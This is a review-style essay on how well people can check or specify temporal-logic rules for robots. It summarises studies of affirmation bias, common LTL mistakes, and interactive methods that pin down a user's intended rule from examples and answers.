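In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check STL constraints on the blue player's movements in a simulated game of capture the flag. Blue has to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home while avoiding red opponents that never move. Participants saw a starting position and a set of constraints, and chose one of three answers. The table gives a simplified, invented example of each answer. In all three, blue starts at home, the flag is 12 steps away, and there are no opponents.

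| Constraint | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F[0,15]( flag ∧ F[0,15] home ) | Valid: every permitted plan wins | Blue must reach the flag and then get home |
| F[0,30] flag ∧ F[0,30] home | Invalid: some permitted plan loses | Blue is at home at the start, so it may go to the flag and stay there |
| F[0,10] flag | Invalid: no plan is possible | Blue can't get there in 10 steps |

The researchers recruited members of the public and specialists in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to specify and check systems. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for every right answer. Some cases showed the constraints as raw formulas, some as English with each condition on its own line, and some as a decision tree.

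On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33 percent, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50 percent, because half of the specifications in the study were valid.

No format was significantly better than the others. Participants tended to prefer the English version, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant, but it didn't make them measurably more accurate. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though all were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

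### Affirmation bias

Participants answered correctly more often than not when a specification was valid, but incorrectly more often than not when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.82 and −1.12, respectively. An effect size is a difference divided by the spread of the scores, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

The researchers call this affirmation bias, a tendency to approve a specification whether or not it is right. They suggest people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In the second row of the table, blue can fetch the flag and bring it home, so a quick check finds a winning plan. Only someone who keeps looking will notice that blue can also stay at the flag. A user who hears "I'll slow down when I'm coming towards you" might similarly picture the robot approaching slowly and say yes, without thinking of it backing past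 them at full speed.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). But the 13 participants most familiar with the field were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Among all participants, the difference was detectable but tiny (effect size 0.09). If household users are similar, a robot would learn little by asking them whether they are sure.

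Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that people could interpret temporal logic. Three cited social science research in support, but none used it in designing their methods. None of the papers tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

### Common misunderstandings of temporal logic

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding LTL's operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these mistakes after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

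Researchers surveyed four groups. In the first, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, and they used the results to design tests for the other three groups. These tests had three tasks: describing a formula in English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and deciding whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula.

| Group | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing one |
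|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was therefore much easier than writing them, which is encouraging for a system that writes the formula and asks the user only to check it. But these participants had all encountered LTL before, and even the researchers described about one formula in seven incorrectly.

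The next table shows household versions of common mistakes. The counts cover all three groups, who wrote 398 formulas and 427 descriptions. X means "at the next step".

| Mistake | Count | Example | What the formula actually requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | 64 when writing | "When the baby is asleep, stay out of the kitchen" becomes baby_asleep → ¬kitchen | The rule applies only at the first moment |
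| Leaving out some other condition | 42 when writing | "Ring the bell exactly once" becomes F( bell ∧ X G ¬bell ) | The robot may ring any number of times before the last ring |
| Using a wrong or extra time operator | 25 when writing | "Drive slowly until you're outside" becomes (G slow) U outside | If it starts indoors, the robot must drive slowly forever |
| Thinking that the event after "until" may never happen | 34 when reading | ¬kitchen U baby_awake | The baby has to wake up at some point |
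| Applying a condition at the wrong time | 24 when reading | X X X bell, read as "the bell rings now" | The bell rings three steps from now |
| Thinking that the first condition must end at "until" | 21 when reading | slow U outside, read as "speed up once outside" | The robot may stay slow |

The mistakes about "until" matter for back-translation because the English word makes them easy to make. Most people don't take "Stay out of the kitchen until the baby wakes" to mean that the baby has to wake, but the LTL formula requires it. A user could approve the sentence and still disagree with the formula.

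Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of this study in which people judged single sequences of events. Participants did better than in the flag game, partly because they had some training and only two possible answers. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones, except when the group of 11 students judged sequences that violated the formula. This exception fits affirmation bias, but it is weak evidence because the group was so small.

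### Does practice help?

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with a similar title, tested whether people check specifications better when they have to work through examples. The 55 participants judged each of ten specifications "valid" or "invalid" for a player who had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near an opponent. One group just answered. The other two had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program checked that the paths satisfied the specification.

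| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths that a program checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, when guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 45 percent in the earlier study, where people had more answers to choose from. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew about 18 percent of the answers in the earlier study and 30 percent in this one.

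Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. But understanding a specification didn't guarantee a correct judgment. When no program checked the paths, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected it. They could find winning paths that the specification allowed, but missed the losing path it also allowed. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine a robot that was trying to get caught. If the specification prevented that, the participant only had to check whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time.

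Later surveys found that even experts make mistakes. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers from students and researchers, many of them about a version of LTL for sequences that end. People recruited through a research symposium on this logic wrote 34 percent of their formulas and 20 percent of their descriptions incorrectly, though some were rushing to finish during the event. Beginners who had only read a textbook wrote 66 percent of formulas incorrectly. After a lecture, they got 63 percent wrong on a harder test.

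*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website designed around these mistakes. It asks multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer reflects a known misconception. If someone keeps leaving out "always", the tutor explains that mistake and asks more questions about it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them incorrectly. The paper doesn't test whether their understanding improved. Such a tutor could be useful for engineers, but few people would take a logic course just to use a household robot.

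### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

A robot could instead explain its formula part by part, as the models do in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, but recent evidence from programming suggests that explanations don't always help.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with descriptions of what each function should do. For each one, a language model had written an assertion, a condition that the function's result should satisfy. Participants judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

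Some assertions came with an explanation in plain English, but the explanations did not improve accuracy overall. People judged assertions less accurately when the explanation was too strict, too loose or wrong than when it was exact. They were also more confident with these flawed explanations than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5).

In one example, a function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it misses two identical numbers, which are as close as possible. It also checks nothing when the function reports that no two numbers are close. In a follow-up study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud, and they often compared an assertion with the description clause by clause. This method can miss such errors because the assertion mentions the list, the distance and the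 threshold, just as the description does.

### How much is a "yes" worth?

The flag game is harder than checking one household rule. Participants had to consider every plan that the specification allowed, whereas a user might only have to decide whether "within 1.5 m of you, I'll move at 0.3 m/s or less" matches what they meant. The study's English version also followed the structure of the formula closely, and ordinary sentences might have worked better. Participants also had to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, while users already know their own wishes.

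Still, users sometimes have to answer the harder question of whether a rule will prevent another fright. They have to think of ways the robot could obey the rule and still scare them, and they have no list of winning conditions to guide them. The same difficulty affects the ratings from people with paralysis, who judged their rules before any robot had followed them.

English that sounds natural can also hide a mistake. In one of the surveys published in 2024, students had to write a formula for a green light that stays on for a while and then goes off for good. Two wrote G green U G ¬green, or "always green until always not green". This sounds right, but "always" covers the whole future, so a light that is on at the start could never go off. Only a light that is never on satisfies the formula. If a robot read this formula back word for word, the user would probably approve it.

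The programmers' results give a rough idea of how much such a yes is worth. Suppose a translator writes 1,000 formulas, of which 900 are right, and users judge them as accurately as the programmers judged assertions:

| | User says yes | User says no |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right formulas | 666 | 234 |
| 100 wrong formulas | 51 | 49 |

When a user approves a formula, the chance that it is right rises from 90 percent to only about 93 percent. A rejection is even less reliable, since 83 percent of the rejected formulas are right. If users caught 90 percent of the wrong formulas instead of 49 percent, an approved formula would be right 98.5 percent of the time. Household users might do better than the programmers because their rules are simpler, or worse because they have no training. Either way, the robot needs an estimate of how often its users notice mistakes before it can treat their approval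 as strong evidence.

People can find mistakes when they check carefully. In *AuXSpec* (2026), reviewers checked 300 formal descriptions of programming problems by comparing each of four parts with the original problem, using a set question for each part. They found errors in 21 problems, and a proof revealed an error in one more. In nine cases, the reviewers found that two parts were both wrong even though a program had already proved that they agreed with each other. The figures don't show how many errors both the reviewers and the proofs missed. A robot could likewise ask the user separately about the distance, the speed and when the rule applies.

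People also make mistakes when they write the rules themselves. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people specifying how to arrange objects often left out requirements when they wrote in plain English, and made mistakes when they wrote in a formal language that translated directly into English. Specifications inferred from their demonstrations were better.

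### Asking for more than a "yes"

Siu and colleagues propose asking people to choose the right specification from several, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them. This should reduce affirmation bias, though it doesn't help if the right option is missing.

They also propose showing examples of the robot's behaviour beside the specification and rewriting specifications in equivalent forms that are easier to understand. For training, they suggest looking at professions such as auditing and quality assurance, whose members practise finding ways to break rules.

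Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find revealing examples automatically by searching for movements with a robustness score just above zero. These movements barely satisfy the formula, so they may include behaviour the user didn't intend to allow. Suppose the robot must move at 0.3 m/s or less when it is closer than 1.5 m to the user. Passing the user at 1.6 m and 0.8 m/s scores max(1.6 − 1.5, 0.3 − 0.8) = +0.1, so the rule permits it. A user who had approved the rule as a sentence might object to a video of that pass. Neither team tested these proposals with users.

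## Can users settle the meaning by judging examples of behaviour?

A robot can show the user one movement and ask whether it would be acceptable, so the user never has to look at a formula. The most useful movements, called distinguishing examples, are those that one reading allows and another forbids, because either answer rules out at least one reading. The path across the wet floor is one, since it separated the two readings of "reach B or reach C while avoiding A".

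### Three videos for eight readings

Suppose a robot has heard "slow down when you come near me" and is unsure about three things: whether "near" means 1.0 or 1.5 m, whether "slow" means at most 0.3 or 0.6 m/s, and whether the rule applies whenever the robot is near or only when it is approaching. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, and three short videos can separate them:

| Video | "That's fine" means | "No" means |
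|---|---|---|
| The robot backs away from you at 0.8 m/s, starting 0.8 m away | Only when approaching | Whenever near |
| It comes towards you at 0.8 m/s and stops 1.2 m away | "Near" is 1.0 m | "Near" is 1.5 m |
| It comes towards you at 0.5 m/s and stops 0.8 m away | "Slow" is up to 0.6 m/s | "Slow" is up to 0.3 m/s |

When the examples are well chosen, each yes-or-no answer halves the list of possible readings, so three answers reduce eight readings to one. Since k answers can separate at most 2ᵏ readings, a thousand readings need at least ten answers. If each example instead tests a single reading against all the others, eight readings can take seven answers.

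But with only three answers, a single mistake leads the robot to the wrong reading. Suppose the speaker wants the strictest reading, so the right answer to every video is "no". In the second video, the camera angle makes the robot look farther away than it is, and the speaker says "that's fine". The robot discards the right reading and settles on 1.0 m. It can't detect the mistake from the other two answers, because every combination of three answers fits exactly one of the eight readings. If users get 8 percent of answers wrong, the chance that all three are right is 78 percent.

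Showing each video twice, and a third time if the answers differ, would raise this to about 95 percent but would take six or seven showings on average. That calculation assumes the mistakes are independent. A misleading camera angle will probably mislead the same person again, so it would be better to test the distance with a different movement.

### Starting from a sentence and a demonstration

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) combines such examples with the user's own words. Its system, LtlTalk, controls a simulated robot on a grid of wet and dry tiles. If LtlTalk can't interpret "take one red item from (7,4)", where (7,4) is a grid position, the user steers the robot through the task once.

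Like the system from Mohammadinejad and colleagues, the program assumes that people stop when the task is done, so no unfinished part of the demonstration should satisfy the formula. It also assumes that they don't pick up more than they need. The program then searches for short formulas that fit, and prefers those whose parts match words in the sentence. In this case it finds four:

- Take one red item.
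- Take one item of any colour.
- Take every red item.
- Cross a wet tile, then take every red item.

Next, the program generates a small world in which the candidate formulas allow different behaviour. It shows the robot picking up a green triangle, the only item at (7,4). The user rejects this, which rules out the "any colour" reading. It then shows the robot keeping to dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The user accepts this, which rules out both formulas with "every". Because the program can generate worlds as well as paths, it can ask about situations that the demonstration didn't contain.

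The researchers ran ten tasks five times each. LtlTalk found the right formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 rounds of interaction. Without interaction, its top-ranked formula was right in only 15 runs. When the program ignored the sentence, only 9 runs succeeded. Dropping the assumption that people stop when they have finished reduced the number of successful runs to 16, so a user who carried on tidying after the demonstration could cause serious errors. Gavran and colleagues report no trials with human participants, so these results don't show how well people would judge the examples.

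Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas were longer than the program's limit. One task was "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)". Even with a higher limit, the program returned a formula that required getting the items in that order, which the demonstration happened to follow. The formula without the order was apparently not on the list, so judging examples couldn't lead to it. A second demonstration solved the problem.

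### From 80 percent to between 94 and 99

In *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2019) start from a translator's ten most likely formulas and need no demonstration. For each formula, a program looks for a path that satisfies it and as few of the others as possible. The user then picks the path that fits the command.

Their example is "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1". The right formula is ¬room_1 U landmark_1, and a wrong candidate is ¬landmark_1 U room_1. Landmark 1 is inside room 1, so every path that satisfies the right formula also satisfies the wrong one. Only a path that the wrong formula allows and the right one forbids can distinguish them, such as one that enters room 1 at another point and then crosses to the landmark. The user has to reject that path to keep the right formula, which may be difficult for people with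 the affirmation bias seen in checks of whole specifications.

The headline result is that the robot could recover from about 80 percent accuracy to between 94 and 99 percent. The researchers tested the parts separately and never ran the whole dialogue:

| Figure | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Right formula ranked first | 78–80% | Measured |
| Right formula among the top ten | 98–99% | Measured |
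| People's accuracy at judging whether a path fits a command | 75–100% | Measured, after excluding 36 of 100 people |
| Accuracy of the whole dialogue | 94–99% | Extrapolated |

The 100 people were online workers who each judged 38 pictures of paths. The study excluded the 36 who scored below 68 percent for not making a genuine effort, a share consistent with an earlier estimate that about 40 percent of such workers don't make one. But some of them may have been trying and found the task hard. On the other hand, the workers were judging commands written by other people, and many said they would have worded them differently, so users judging their own commands might do better.

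The extrapolated range fits a simple sum. About 80 percent of translations are already right, and for another 19 percent the right one is on the list, so users who are right 75 percent of the time would bring the total to 80 + 0.75 × 19 = 94 percent, and perfect users would bring it to 99. This sum assumes that asking never spoils a translation that was already right, but the robot doesn't know which ones those are. If it asked about every command and users chose the right path 75 percent of the time, only about 74 percent of commands would end up right, compared with about 80 percent without asking. Users would have to be right about 81 percent of the time for the robot to break even.

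### Learning a rule from yes and no alone

A program can also learn a formula without a sentence. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use a version of LTL for sequences that end. Their method works as follows:

1. The user labels a few sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
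3. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a sequence that only one of the two formulas accepts. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing, and it drops the rival without asking.
4. Otherwise, the user labels the sequence. The program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If that includes the current guess, the rival becomes the new guess.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining formula differs in meaning from the guess.

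In their main example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between:

G( pickup → X( ¬pickup U deliver ) )

Three of the labels show how the alternatives disappear:

| Sequence | Label | A formula that this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup, then delivery | Acceptable | G ¬pickup, "never pick anything up" |
| Pickup and delivery at the same moment | Unacceptable | G( pickup → F deliver ), because "eventually" includes now |
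| Pickup, pickup, delivery | Unacceptable | G( pickup → F X deliver ), because one later delivery satisfies it for both pickups |

The program also prompts the user for any missing requirement, and the user answers that the object should be delivered after a pickup. With this hint, the program needs 16 labels, including the two it started with, instead of 20.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the program could ask about any sequence of events. For the other 16, it could ask only about sequences that were possible in a simulated environment, such as an office or a taxi route. When it compared all rival formulas, it found one equivalent to the target in every run. Beyond the ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence was allowed and 2.5 more in the environments, so a user would have to judge about 16 sequences in the first case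 and 12 or 13 in the second.

That is still a small number, given that the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. If each formula had a different meaning, it would take at least 23 yes-or-no answers to guarantee finding the right one. But many of the formulas are rewordings of one another, and an unexpected answer can rule out far more than half of the remaining formulas.

The perfect success rate depends on the right formula being on the list. In these tests, the program searched formulas up to one symbol longer than the target, which assumes the target's length is roughly known. Raising the limit quickly makes the search larger and slower. With a limit two symbols above the longest targets, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds. Because LTL leaves out the numbers, the method also can't determine whether "near" means 1.0 or 1.5 m.

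The program also treats two formulas as the same if no sequence possible in the environment satisfies one but not the other. In the taxi test, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. Similarly, if the only way into a kitchen is through the hall, a home robot could confuse "go to the kitchen" with "go through the hall to the kitchen", and the mistake would stay hidden until another route opened, such as a back door.

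### Wrong labels and wrong hints

A simulated teacher answered all the questions and never mislabelled a sequence. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work. As described, the method permanently removes the right formula after a single wrong label, so at the same 8 percent error rate the right formula would survive 16 labels only 26 percent of the time.

The tests included wrong hints. The program can use a hint about the kind of mistake, such as a missing event or a wrong order, in two ways. It can first compare the rival formulas that fit the hint, or it can search only those formulas and try others if none of them agrees with the labels.

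| Use of the hint | Labels needed with a correct hint | Runs that succeed with a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 16.2 (any sequence), 12.5 (environments) | – |
| Change the order of comparison | 16.0, 12.4 | 100%, 100% |
| Restrict the search | 14.6, 10.5 | 74%, 54% |

Using a hint safely saves almost no labels, and the use that saves one or two can make the robot miss the right formula. More specific hints, such as the one in the delivery example, have the same problem. Correct hints of this kind saved about two labels on average, but when the hints were wrong, only 58 percent of runs succeeded. People often give the wrong reason for a complaint, so a household robot should probably use hints only to decide what to ask first.

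Trials with real users provide some evidence on how to handle wrong labels. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called PICK, in which a language model proposes about four formal expressions and users accept or reject examples that separate them, or say that they are unsure. In early trials with patterns for matching text, a single contrary answer eliminated a candidate, and many participants eliminated all of them. When the researchers required two contrary answers instead, participants eliminated every candidate noticeably less often.

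With this version, people chose text patterns and access rules significantly more accurately. On LTL, novices did as well as participants trained in it. This is encouraging because even experts find it hard to check LTL formulas directly. PICK can also finish with no candidates left, which means that the translations were wrong or the user's answers were inconsistent. A robot could then ask the user to restate the request instead of acting on the least bad formula.

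### Lists, animations and real movements

"Pickup, pickup, delivery" is easy to judge as a list, but with three conditions, each moment in a sequence can combine them in eight ways, and a list of six such moments would be tedious to read. The average of 16 labels came from a simulated teacher, so it doesn't measure how tiring the labelling would be for a person. Prasad and colleagues advise keeping examples small and understandable on their own, and LtlTalk looks for the shortest path in the simplest world.

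An animation is probably easier to follow than a list, but it also gives the user more to object to. Someone might reject a path because the robot brushes past a table, when the example was meant to test only whether the robot may take a green item. The program would then remove the wrong formulas. None of these studies compares lists with animations.

The robot can also act out the example. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), users taught a robot to set a dinner table. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate formula and performs the sequence whose acceptability is most uncertain. For example, to find out whether the plate must come before the bowl, it can put the bowl down first and see whether the user objects. The formulas it learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended ones, where 1 means identical. This is better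 evidence than a simulation, although the method still assumes that the teacher's judgements are perfect.

A robot can act out an example with bowls without harming anyone, but it shouldn't test whether someone minds a fast approach by rushing at them. It would have to show them a video or describe the movement instead.

### Examples or questions in words?

The methods differ a lot in how much they ask of the user:

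| Method | What the user provides | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadinejad and colleagues | A sentence, one or two demonstrations, answers in words | 1 to 3 |
| Gavran and colleagues | A sentence, one demonstration, judgements of examples | 2.4 |
| Roy and Huang | Judgements of examples, with no sentence | 12.5 to 16.2 |

The tasks were different, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but reading sentences is clearly much less work for users than judging examples. At 16.2 labels per rule, twenty household rules would require 324 judgements. With the best back-translation system described earlier, users would read about 27 short texts.

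A verbal answer can also contain much more information than a yes or no. In the lamp-and-cube task from Mohammadinejad and colleagues, one question about order removed six of nine formulas. If "near" could mean any distance from 0.5 to 2.5 m in steps of 10 cm, finding the right one of these 21 values takes up to five videos, whereas a user who knows the distance could just say "a metre and a half". Many people have no figure in mind but would recognise a movement that is too close.

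Examples are better at exposing mistakes in the finished formula. A short animation of the robot picking up the cube first would have shown the user what was wrong with the final lamp-and-cube formula.

A robot can also ask the user to choose from general descriptions of behaviour. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues propose this for computer programs in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), because they think labelled examples are prone to error and may miss what the user intended. For the frightened speaker, the options might be "always drive slowly", "slow down when approaching", "announce yourself" and "keep your distance". One answer could settle a question that would otherwise take at least two videos, but the user would again have to imagine how the robot might follow each rule.

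### What examples miss

Random examples often miss rare errors. When Roy and Huang let the program stop after comparing only three rival formulas, 135 runs in the environments ended with a wrong formula. Sixty random tests exposed only three of these errors, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected gave the wrong verdict on at most 0.2 percent of random sequences. Such errors can still be important, because a rule about a fire or a fall matters only in rare situations. A program that searches for disagreements between formulas can find these cases, provided that both the correct formula and the wrong one are on its list.

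If no formula on the list mentions a condition, the search won't deliberately vary it. With "vacuum the living room", a program that considers only different deadlines and areas will never generate a video with someone asleep on the sofa. The user can approve every example, and the robot may still vacuum while someone is sleeping there.

Comfort is also hard to judge on a screen. A person watching a video may accept a robot that passes 1.2 m away at 0.5 m/s, then flinch when it passes their armchair at the same distance and speed.

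Finally, a label doesn't include the speaker's reason for it. The robot can vary speed and warnings separately to test which of them bothered the speaker. But if the speaker was frightened because their back was turned, and the robot has no condition for which way a person is facing, no series of examples will lead it to the cause. The speaker could have given the reason directly by saying "I didn't see you coming."
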